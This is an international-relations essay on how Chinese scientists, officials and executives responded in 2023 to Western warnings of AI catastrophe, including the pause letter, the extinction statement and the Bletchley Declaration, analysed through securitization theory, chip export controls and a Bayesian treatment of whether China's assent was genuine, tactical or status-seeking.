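# How China received Western warnings of AI catastrophe in 2023

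## The warnings of 2023 and China's position when they were made

In 2023 scientists, company leaders and governments, most of them Western, warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. A remedy would have had to cover China, the main competitor of the United States in AI. Some Chinese scientists signed the warnings. Others in China suspected that Western calls for a pause were meant to hold competitors back. In November 2023 the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at a summit in Britain. Two weeks earlier President Xi Jinping had announced China's own statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative.

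There are at least three possible explanations for why China went along with the warnings, to the extent that it did. Relevant people there may have believed them. China may have wanted time, technology or relief from pressure. It may also have wanted recognition as a leading maker of AI rules. More than one of these explanations may be right, since a scientist and a diplomat can support the same text for different reasons.

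### What the warnings asked for

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, 27,565 had signed. The signatories wrote that AI systems were starting to match humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They feared floods of propaganda, the automation of all jobs and, in the most extreme case, the loss of control of civilisation.

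The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop immediately, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not want a halt to AI in general. They named no country, although a halt for all key actors would have had to bind Chinese laboratories too. They did not explain in the letter how anyone would check compliance across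 borders.

The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that people had maliciously added false signatures to the letter before its official release, but it vouched for the names at the top. The institute's selection of prominent signatories includes Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; and AI professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that reducing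 the risk would require global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but the statement does not call for any particular measure, so a person could sign it and still oppose a pause.

The British government then took up the subject, and on 4 September it published its objectives for a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit would address frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction for the public, named two dangers as the focus. These were misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums. It hoped for a shared understanding of the risks, a process for further collaboration, safety measures by individual organisations,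 joint research, and a display of what safe AI could do for the world.

Between March and September, the demands weakened considerably, from a verifiable halt to a shared understanding and more meetings. China's government endorsed only a text with milder demands.

### Securitization and its audience

The signatories were attempting what political scientists call securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The securitizing actor is the person or body that declares the threat, and the audience is the people whose agreement that actor needs for the measures. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, traces the idea to scholars in Copenhagen at the end of the Cold War, who treated such a declaration as an act rather than a description, much like a promise.

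Suppose a mayor tells a town in a drought that its reservoir will be dry within weeks, and asks for the power to shut off every household's water at night, which the council would never grant in an ordinary year. The mayor is the securitizing actor, the council and the residents are the audience, and the night-time shut-off is the exceptional measure. If the council refuses, the mayor has made what theorists call a securitizing move, and it has failed. According to E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, an issue becomes securitized only when the audience agrees about the threat and supports the extraordinary measures. The term applies whether or not the reservoir is really running dry.

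If a second town, upstream and on bad terms with the first, draws on the same reservoir, the mayor cannot give it orders, and its people may think he simply wants their water. But unless they stop pumping, the first town's sacrifice achieves little, so the mayor needs the agreement of the people with the least reason to trust him. Baele and Thomson list the speaker's legitimacy among the conditions for success, and a speaker has little legitimacy in the eyes of a rival.

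A rival state is in the same position when it hears a warning about AI. A government that presents an issue as a security threat at home can usually then pass a law and enforce it. No Western government could enforce a pause in China, and a pause that China did not join would have let Chinese laboratories carry on alone. A rival can also sign a text without believing the warning, or share the fear without signing anything.

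A further difficulty in 2023 was that Americans were describing AI as a threat in two ways at once. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 texts by American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and news media. It found that most of the technical and scientific organisations portrayed AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, which calls for worldwide coordination. The government texts described AI partly as a risk to be met with regulation and prevention, and partly as a threat, in military terms and with reference to adversaries. China is part of the audience for a warning about humanity, but it is a large part of the threat in a warning about adversaries.

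The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers so often fail to act together on dangers to everyone. In the abstract of his thesis, which appears on a memorial page titled *Nathan A Sears*, he argued that whether they act together depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups over the state, and leaders' beliefs about threats. He wrote that common action fails when these conditions favour national security and the fear of "the Other" outweighs the fear of the shared danger.

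*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, credits securitization theory with explaining why AI reached the security agenda, but finds it much less useful for explaining what institutions then do about the threat. The study starts from the observation that governments now talk about AI in similar terms but act quite differently. Similar statements from Beijing and London are therefore weak evidence that their policies are similar.

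### China's plan, its models and its chips

China was trying to catch up in AI when the warnings came. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020 China was to keep pace with the leading countries. By 2025 it was to achieve major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some applications. By 2030 it was to lead in theory, technology and applications and be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and openly linked it to national defence.

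The State Council also acknowledged China's weaknesses in its 2017 AI plan. China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and it had far too few top researchers. The plan also contained a good deal about risk. The State Council wanted laws and ethical norms, an early-warning mechanism, and the ability to assess and control AI systems by 2025. It promised that China would take an active part in the global governance of AI. So when Chinese officials talked of controllable AI and international rules in 2023, they were not necessarily responding to the West, and the view that their concern was genuine needs better evidence than those phrases.

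In March 2023 American companies led in the kind of model the warnings were about. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but no Chinese company had yet released a model as capable as GPT-4, the threshold set in the pause letter.

China needed advanced chips to catch up. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised processors working together, and the best of these were American designs. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted their sale to China. According to *US expands export restrictions on advanced semiconductors* (2023), a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the rules were meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors.

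A year later, on 17 October 2023, Washington tightened the rules. The 2022 version had tested both a chip's computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a designer could comply by slowing the connection without reducing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, describes the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The bureau dropped connection speed as a test, kept the performance limit and added a limit on "performance density", so that a chip over either limit needs a licence. It also required notice of some sales of chips just below the limits. It extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent are in China, which closed the route through foreign subsidiaries, and it widened the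 controls on chip-making equipment.

The bureau said advanced AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and could be used in electronic warfare and signals intelligence. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses, but not the danger that people might lose control of AI. That October, one Western government was preparing to discuss AI's risks to humanity with China, while another was cutting off China's access to the hardware because it considered China a threat. The tactical reading is plausible largely because of that fortnight's events, since a country under such pressure has reasons to look cooperative whatever it believes.

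### Who decides in China

Several bodies in China received the warnings, and they have different powers. The Communist Party leadership, headed by Xi, sets the general line, including the balance between growth and control. The State Council wrote the 2017 plan to the requirements of the Party's Central Committee. Only the Party leadership could decide to make a major sacrifice, such as giving up a year of progress in AI.

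The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad and negotiates the wording of international texts, but it has no say over how laboratories train their models. The Ministry of Science and Technology is more directly involved in research. The 2017 plan placed an implementation office inside it and put it in charge of the major state AI projects, so its officials influence which research is funded, including safety research.

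The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes the rules for AI services offered to the public and can keep a product off the market. Much of its work is regulating content. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that Chinese officials worry that AI will produce "unhealthy" or "illegal" information. The paper also describes TC260, a committee that writes national cybersecurity standards and has issued detailed requirements for generative AI.

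State-backed laboratories, such as those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, choose research topics within the state's priorities. Their scientists advise officials and can sign a foreign letter in their own names without committing the government. According to *US-China perspectives*, an influential minority of Chinese scholars has voiced concern about existential risk. Companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent decide which models to train and, within the regulator's rules, which to release. A pause would hurt them more directly than anyone else.

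Of the audiences in China, the public has the least influence on policy. In the usual theory of securitization, citizens are the audience that counts, because a government has to persuade them. But the State Council's 2017 plan includes "public opinion guidance", under which old and new media should make the healthy development of AI a consensus of the whole society. Chinese public opinion on AI risk is worth knowing, but it is a weaker guide to official policy than a poll would be in Britain.

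### Anquan

The Chinese word anquan covers both "safety", which English speakers connect with accidents and faults, and "security", which they connect with attackers and the protection of the state. A translator has to pick one, and the choice affects what an English reader thinks a Chinese official is afraid of. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan uses both words, calling for AI development that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", applications that are "secure and controllable", and an "AI security supervision and evaluation system" built by the state. An English reader could easily take these for separate policies. Translation into Chinese creates the same problem, since the Chinese name of Britain's AI Safety Summit can be read as referring to a summit on AI security.

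A single official document can use anquan to cover everything from censorship to long-term danger. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI oblige companies to use keyword lists and classification models to monitor what users type, and also to pay close attention to the technology's possible long-term risks. An official who promises AI anquan may be thinking of illegal posts, stolen data, foreign hackers, or a system that escapes human control. His use of the word is not enough to show that he shares the fear behind the extinction statement. The narrower term shikong, "loss of control", is a better sign, and a description of what would get out of control and how is better still.

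### Timeline, March to November 2023

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March.
- 22 March: the date on the pause letter, which reached the news a week later.
- 11 April: the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI.
- 28 April: the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of some two dozen leaders, called for attention to the development of general AI and to the prevention of its risks.
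- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.
- 13 July: the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies published the final "interim measures" for generative AI, in force from 15 August.
- 18 July: the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, with Britain in the chair.
- 4 September: Britain published the objectives of its summit.
- 17 October: the United States tightened its chip export controls.
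- 18 October: Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing.
- 1 November: 28 countries, China and the United States among them, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement".
- 2 November: ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies backed a statement on safety testing. The list of participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not include China.
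- 15 November: Xi and President Joe Biden met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI.
- 16 November: the tightened American rule on advanced chips took effect.

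## What it means for a rival state to accept a warning

In 2023 Chinese scientists signed warnings about AI, and Chinese diplomats signed a declaration. Whether China accepted the warnings depends on what counts as acceptance, which securitization theory does not define very precisely.

### Formal and moral support

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of securitization theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* summarises their view that a threat claim succeeds only if the audience accepts it. But the audience has at least two things to accept, the danger and the remedy. A Chinese official could agree that AI might escape human control and still think that ordinary regulation was enough.

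In 2005 the political scientist Thierry Balzacq distinguished two kinds of support that an audience can give. Formal support is official assent, such as a vote or a signature, and moral support is the conviction that the threat is real. An audience can give one without the other. In the example of the shared reservoir, the upstream town's council might sign a joint statement that the water is running out but keep pumping. Or its engineers might be terrified while the council refuses to sign anything its neighbour has drafted.

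Unlike a vote, a signature on an international declaration usually gives nobody the legal power to act. A Chinese leader who doubts the danger has little reason to order laboratories to slow down unless he gets something in return.

Critics have long complained that securitization theory leaves both "audience" and "acceptance" vague. Adam Côté's *Agents without agency* (2016) examines who the audience is and how it takes part, drawing on 32 empirical studies. Côté argues that theorists should treat the audience as an active participant that affects what comes to count as security. *The securitization audience* compares it to a congregation that says "amen", whose response is essential even though someone else makes the call. That comparison fits a rival government poorly, because China's diplomats could ask for changes to the text before agreeing to it, and its leaders could publish their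 own principles, as Xi did that October.

Wertman and Kaunert (2023) distinguish two kinds of audience. A state's own rules create a formal audience, such as a parliament whose vote the law requires. A political audience is one whose agreement matters because the people involved think it does. No rule required the signatories of the pause letter to persuade China's leaders, who were instead a political audience. Their agreement was essential if the pause was to include "all key actors".

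Some groups of states have built institutions for declaring threats together. *Collective securitisation in the EU* (Floyd, 2018) discusses a theory of such institutions by James Sperling and Mark Webber, who applied it first to NATO and then to the European Union. The member states keep their sovereignty, but the institution can make the declaration, respond to it and set policy. China and the Western powers had nothing comparable for AI in 2023.

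A state accepts a warning formally when its authorised representatives assent to a text that describes the danger. It accepts the warning morally when the people who could order a remedy believe in the danger. Accepting the remedy is a further step, which those people take only when they put it into effect, and the laboratories and officials who have to apply it will have their own view of its drawbacks. In 2023 China plainly gave formal support to a mild text, but it is harder to establish whether the people who could order a remedy believed in the danger.

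### Warnings on behalf of humanity

Most threat claims concern a particular country. A claim that something threatens all of humanity, and that humanity must act, is an attempt at macrosecuritization, a term from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). They observed that earlier work had focused on states and similar groups, partly because such groups can easily present each other as threats, and partly because a claim about the whole world has trouble finding an audience, since there is no world parliament to vote on it.

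Nathan Sears concluded in his thesis that the great powers decide the matter between them, because no world body has both the authority and the means to act for humanity. In a separate paper he counted as great powers only the states able to endanger humanity by themselves, which were China, Russia and the United States. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), a forum post that applies Sears's work to AI, describes the great powers as both the main securitizing actors and the main audiences. On this view, Washington has to persuade Beijing of the danger, and both governments also have to persuade themselves.

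Accepting a warning is difficult for a rival state because warnings about humanity and warnings about adversaries compete for its leaders' attention. Sears calls the first "humanity securitization", which favours mutual restraint, and the second "national securitization", which favours staying ahead. A government focused on adversaries will see a pause as a danger in itself. Deogin shows how far national security can dominate a single text, using Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read American essay on advanced AI. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it calls for the United States to win.

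For a warning about a danger to humanity to work on a rival great power, its leaders have to believe that the danger is real, that it matters more than the rivalry, and that the other side thinks so too. By Sears's definition, as Deogin quotes it, macrosecuritization fails whenever states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger, so it could fail even if every great power signed a declaration.

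Scholars disagree about how often such attempts have worked. Deogin, following Sears, counts those concerning the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons as at least partial successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They look for the reason in how people think about time, because an audience has to regard humanity's time as possibly finite to accept a warning of extinction. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how success is measured. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, limited the number of states that have them but left large arsenals in place.

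Biological weapons, one of the three cases in Sears's thesis, show why a state's signature on a treaty is weak evidence that it will comply. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the whole class of weapons, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors to check whether states complied.

### Three readings of acceptance

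On the genuine reading, China accepted the warning because it believed it. On the tactical reading, China hoped to gain time, technology or relief from pressure, and on the standing reading, it wanted to be recognised as a rule-maker. The upstream council could likewise sign the same statement about the reservoir because it fears a drought, because it hopes its neighbour will lift a ban on selling it pumps, or because it wants to chair the board that will manage the river.

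These readings correspond fairly closely to an older debate about China and arms control. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, studied Chinese diplomats in four international security settings between 1980 and 2000, and asked why China took on commitments that did not obviously add to its power. He proposed three processes by which contact with other governments can change a state's behaviour. Ambrosetti (2010), in *Social States*, a French review with the same title as the book, sets out how they differ:

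- Persuasion means that officials come to hold new beliefs about causes or about right and wrong.
- Social influence means that officials respond to approval and disapproval because they want to protect their country's status.
- Mimicking is what a cautious newcomer does in an unfamiliar setting, when he copies the others before he knows the rules.

Persuasion is the mechanism behind the genuine reading, and social influence is close to the standing reading. The tactical reading belongs to the school Johnston was arguing against. Olson (2012) explains in another review of the book, *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, that this school takes a state's preferences as fixed and expects cooperation to follow from side payments, sanctions and links between issues. Mimicking fits none of the three readings well. A ministry might set up an office for AI risk simply because its foreign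 counterparts had one, without any belief about the danger or particular plan to profit.

Research on treaties also helps separate the motives. *Status as a Reward*, an essay by an international lawyer at Tufts University, distinguishes between the gains from cooperating under a treaty and financial or technical help with complying. A government that fears an AI disaster wants the gains from cooperation, because other countries' restraint makes it safer. A government that signs for tactical reasons wants something closer to financial or technical help. Status is a different kind of reward, because it exists only in the opinion of others.

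A country can seek standing by obeying the rules or by writing them. Johnston treated China mostly as a newcomer whom others influenced, and Olson objects that he ignored how the other participants changed. Hulvey instead describes Chinese officials trying to persuade other governments, in negotiations about cyberspace, to write new rules for the subject rather than apply all existing international law. The interpretation that China was seeking standing in 2023 includes both kinds of behaviour.

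If each reading were the whole truth, one would expect different conduct:

| | Genuine | Tactical | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern appears before anyone offers a reward for it | Agreement comes when pressure is high or a concession is close | Agreement comes at prominent meetings, often beside Chinese proposals |
| Rules at home | Limits on powerful systems, even where they slow Chinese developers | Little beyond what the state wanted anyway | Rules that foreigners can see and copy |
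| Foreign and home audiences | Much the same warning to both | Danger abroad, growth at home | The strongest language before governments whose support China wants |
| When rewards vanish | Restraint continues | Cooperation lapses | Restraint continues while others are watching |

Timing is the weakest of these tests. GPT-4 came out and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same year, so someone who believed the warnings and someone who only wanted a bargaining advantage would both have begun to speak of danger in 2023. Audience is a more useful test. A warning in a Chinese document that tells officials what to do is stronger evidence than the same warning in an English speech, because officials at home may act on it. But the drafters of a domestic document may also have foreign readers in mind, and the Party's most important deliberations are secret.

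The best test would come when the rewards disappear, but an observer may wait years for that, and rewards seldom disappear all at once. In the meantime, the most informative evidence is a costly signal, an act that a party would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. The act has to burden the party sending the signal. A rule that harms only foreign companies, or one that the censors wanted anyway, places very little burden on the Chinese state and so is weak evidence that it fears losing control of AI.

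### China and the nuclear test ban

China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 is a good test of these distinctions, because three decades have passed and Johnston studied it closely. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions underground, underwater, in the atmosphere and in outer space, and it set up a worldwide system to detect them (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*). China had carried out 45 tests by then, and the United States more than a thousand. A ban would therefore keep China behind in a technology its army considered vital, roughly as a global pause on AI training would have done in 2023.

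The timing favours a tactical explanation. China kept testing nuclear weapons during the test-ban negotiations and evidently waited to stop until it had the results it most needed. It exploded its last declared device on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium, and signed the treaty on 24 September, the first day it could.

Yet the ban did hurt China's interests, mainly those of the army, which wanted to complete its nuclear programme. According to Ambrosetti's account of the book, Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China condemnation and preserve its image as a "responsible" great power. Non-Western states had also criticised China's tests between 1993 and 1996, and China had long presented itself as their friend. Johnston classed the case as social influence, which supports the reading that China acted to protect its standing. His example of persuasion was the ASEAN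 Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asian and Pacific states, where he thought Chinese officials had come to believe in cooperation itself.

China's behavior after the rewards shrank is harder to interpret. In 1999 the United States Senate refused to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China has not ratified it either, and the treaty cannot enter into force until both countries and several others do. If China had been convinced of the case for a ban, it could have ratified first and put pressure on Washington. But it has announced no further tests, although American officials have questioned how strictly it keeps to the ban. It would probably have resumed testing if it had signed only to gain time, though it also had a self-interested reason not to, since a Chinese test would free the United States to test as well.

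On the whole, the test ban best supports the standing reading, though the choice of date looks tactical. There is little sign that Chinese leaders had come to see nuclear testing as a grave danger in itself. The evidence could be firmer. Johnston carried out more than 120 interviews, but Olson points out that they were anonymous and dated from 1996 to 2001, and that Chinese security policy is secretive. Ambrosetti doubts that one can separate reputation from material power so neatly, because officials can often use a good reputation to obtain resources. He also thinks Johnston struggled to rule out the possibility that China joined these bodies to counter American pressure. If he is right, the tactical and standing readings overlap, and sometimes no evidence will separate them.

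China did not give way to every criticism in those years. In 1996 it accepted tighter standards for landmines, but it refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, which banned anti-personnel mines altogether, and it rejected appeals about human rights. Ambrosetti notes that campaigning organisations drove the Ottawa talks, which took place outside the usual diplomatic channels. Shame seems to have worked on China when it came from governments whose opinion China valued, in a forum China recognised. If that pattern held, an open letter from an American institute would have had little effect on Beijing, and a meeting of governments would have had more.

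China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is weaker evidence of belief than its signature on the test ban. Johnson reports that the test-ban monitors detected North Korea's underground explosions, so a signatory that cheated was at real risk of being caught. No comparable system existed for the training of AI models in 2023. The test ban also forbade something the Chinese army was doing, whereas the Bletchley Declaration did not require any Chinese laboratory to stop its work.

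### How much an act can prove

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why a cheap signature is so uninformative. Suppose an observer has no initial preference among the three readings and gives each a probability of one third. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Let the chance that China would sign a mild declaration be 0.9 if the genuine reading is true, 0.8 if the tactical one is, and 0.9 if the standing one is. For each reading the observer multiplies the initial probability by the chance of a signature, then divides by the sum of the three products:

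P(genuine | signature) = (1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.35

The tactical reading comes out at 31% and the standing reading at 35%. (The three readings add up to 101% because of rounding.) The observer has learned very little, because China would very probably have signed in any of the three cases.

Suppose the observer instead learns of a costly domestic measure, such as a law that makes Chinese laboratories delay their most capable models until outsiders have tested them. The chance of such a law is 0.5 under the genuine reading, 0.1 under the tactical reading and 0.2 under the standing reading. If each reading again starts at one third, the genuine reading rises to 62.5%, the tactical reading falls to 12.5% and the standing reading falls to 25%. The result depends on the ratios between the chances. The law is five times as likely under the genuine reading as under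 the tactical one, even though its chance under the genuine reading is only one half.

If China both signed and passed the law, and the signature made the law neither more nor less likely under any given reading, the figures would be about 63%, 11% and 25%. The signature adds almost nothing to the evidence from the law. The absence of a law would be evidence against the genuine reading, but weaker evidence than a law would be for it. With no law, and leaving the signature aside, the probability of the genuine reading would fall from 33% to about 23%.

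This estimate depends on whether a government with no fear of AI would be unlikely to take the measure. If the law also lets the state inspect models for forbidden political content, such a government might well want it, so the chance of the law might be 0.4 under both the tactical and the standing readings. The probability of the genuine reading then reaches only about 38%. Most disputes about China's sincerity are ultimately about these numbers, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how likely a cynical government would have been to do the same thing.

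The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three readings is true, but an official may fear loss of control, hope for better access to chips and enjoy seeing his country's name on a declaration at the same time. The observer then has to ask which motive was strong enough to produce the act on its own. The 62.5% in the example is the observer's confidence that belief was the reason for the act, not a measure of how sincere Chinese leaders were.

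Different parts of a state can also have different motives, as the army and the diplomats did over the test ban, and those motives change over time. When China joined the UN Conference on Disarmament around 1980, its officials copied the procedures and working papers of other delegations, and the foreign ministry built a group of arms-control experts to keep up with the talks. Ambrosetti describes how that group competed with the army and the nuclear scientists and won the lead in coordinating policy. By then the group had its own reasons to want China in the talks, whatever the leadership had intended when it sent the first delegation.

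## The suspicion that calls to pause were meant to hold competitors back

China's army disliked the nuclear test ban partly because a ban would have kept China behind. Chinese AI companies had similar grounds for distrusting the pause letter of March 2023. It came from an American institute, American companies led the field, and the US government was already trying to slow China down with export controls on chips. The suspicion can take the form of an argument:

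1. The people who ask for a pause lead the field or compete in it.
2. A pause would preserve their position.
3. Their conduct contradicts their words.
4. So the warning is a ploy.

This argument is weak against the pause letter but much stronger against an essay that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published in September 2026. Chinese critics made the accusation openly when that essay appeared.

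### Who asked for the pause

Several signatories did compete in AI. Besides Musk, they included Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran the start-up Conjecture (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Musk had helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it. His foundation was also a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

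The leading AI companies did not ask for a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the milder statement on extinction risk two months later. Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both signed the pause letter, had no company competing with OpenAI. The fact-checking site Cofacts recorded a Chinese translation that circulated in Taiwan, *暫停巨型 AI 實驗*, which lists both men above Musk among the signatories. The press in China, as elsewhere, focused on Musk, and the Party tabloid Global Times called it "Musk's open letter", so a reader who knew only this coverage would have taken the letter for a businessman's project.

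If Musk or Mostaque had a selfish motive, it was most likely to hold back OpenAI, which was ahead of both of them. Chinese companies were also behind OpenAI, so they would have gained too.

### Whom the pause would have bound

The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause only in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 March 2023 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, wrote on the social network Weibo that Chinese developers were about two years behind that level. If he was right, no Chinese laboratory would have had to stop training its models.

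A cap of this kind helps whoever is behind. Suppose China trails by 24 months and advances at the pace the leader used to keep. If the leader stops at the cap for six months while China carries on below it, the gap shrinks to 18 months. If the cap lasts two years, China draws level. A worldwide halt to all training of large models would keep the gap at 24 months, but the signatories had not asked for that. Zhou seems to have recognized the advantage to China. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause* reports that he wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own models.

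A six-month pause might have shrunk OpenAI's lead by much less than six months, because the company could have gone on buying chips, collecting data and designing GPT-4's successor. The audits and regulators that the letter's signatories also wanted would have outlasted the pause. A rich American company could bear their cost more easily than a newcomer, and Beijing would hardly have welcomed foreigners tracking Chinese data centres. A suspicious Chinese reader therefore had more reason to worry about the permanent rules than about the pause.

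Some Americans drew the opposite conclusion. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a six-month pause, arguing that it would simply benefit China. Das (2023), an Indian journalist, went further in *Halting AI*, arguing that China and Musk shared an "ulterior motive" because both were behind and would gain if OpenAI stopped. He offered no evidence that the Chinese scientists who supported the letter were serving any such plan, but he was probably right about who stood to gain from a short pause.

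Chinese and American suspicions that a pause would favour the other country can both be reasonable if each side expects the other to cheat, though they cannot both be right about a pause that everyone observes. A Chinese official who thinks OpenAI would carry on in secret will conclude that China would lose, and an American who thinks the same of a Chinese laboratory will conclude that America would. The signatories could not answer either concern because they had not worked out how to detect cheating abroad.

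### What the signatories did afterwards

Musk's conduct is the best evidence of hypocrisy. He announced a new AI company, xAI, on 12 July 2023 (DW, *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作*, 2023), less than four months after the date on the letter and well before a six-month pause would have ended.

The large laboratories also kept working, though their heads had not signed the letter. Max Tegmark, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them. On his account, an executive may sincerely fear the technology and still build it, because a company that stops alone loses its place to a rival. Continued training therefore does little to show whether an executive's fear was sincere, since one who was lying would also have carried on. Musk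 is harder to excuse, because he launched a competing company despite having called on others to pause.

Even so, Musk's conduct is evidence about Musk. Tens of thousands of people signed, most of whom had no AI company to protect.

Even if the motives were bad, it would not follow that the warning was false. A company that sells flood barriers profits from flood warnings, including accurate ones. A Chinese leader who was certain that Musk wanted to hold OpenAI back would have had good reason to ignore Musk's opinion and ask someone else, but he would have learned nothing about whether people could lose control of AI.

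### Chinese comment on the pause letter

Explicit accusations that the calls for a pause were meant to hold competitors back are hard to find in Chinese commentary from 2023. Most commentators who rejected the pause gave other reasons.

Zhou's reply was the most prominent. In Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), he argued that GPT would bring an industrial revolution more significant than the invention of the internet and raise the competitiveness of nations, so China had to catch up. He said that although he was in the security business himself, he firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". (China Daily translated this as the greatest "insecurity".) His word for security, anquan, covers both the security that 360 sells and the safety that the signatories were worried about. *360 Security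 Group founders says it's too early to worry* (Liu, 2023) took its headline from Zhou's other point, that a country two years behind GPT-4 did not yet need to think about the risks.

Zhou opposed a pause even though he accepted that AI was dangerous. In the same Weibo post, according to Jiang, he predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might evolve into a new species. He admitted that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would create. He also had a commercial reason to oppose a pause, since 360 was developing its own model.

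Other executives gave their views the same day at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of politicians and business leaders on the island of Hainan. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, told China Daily that her company did not want a stop or a slowdown and that nobody could reverse a technology once it had advanced, though she wanted AI to be "safe, controllable". Shen Dou of Baidu urged Chinese companies to act as soon as possible rather than overthink. The economist Justin Yifu Lin thought people should embrace technological change rather than worry about it. Jin Xianmin, a quantum researcher in Shanghai whom Global Times quoted, opposed the letter because he thought human civilisation should be able to move forward. In these reports, none of them accused the signatories of trying to hold China back.

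Tsinghua CISS's *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* ("Experts call for a pause in AI development", 2023) described the letter neutrally on 7 April and did not voice the suspicion that it was meant to hold competitors back. The digest, which a security institute at Tsinghua University produced for Chinese readers, predicted that the organisers would struggle to persuade the wider technology community and that governments were unlikely to act quickly.

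One state newspaper even supported the pause. China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), an editorial of 3 April, said it was time to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems, and that this was the only way to keep them from becoming uncontrollable. China Daily belongs to the Party's propaganda apparatus but publishes in English, largely for foreigners, so the editorial is poor evidence of what officials were telling each other. A photo caption beside it reported that leading Chinese companies did not want a pause. Still, the paper's editors evidently did not think the letter so hostile to China that they had to attack it.

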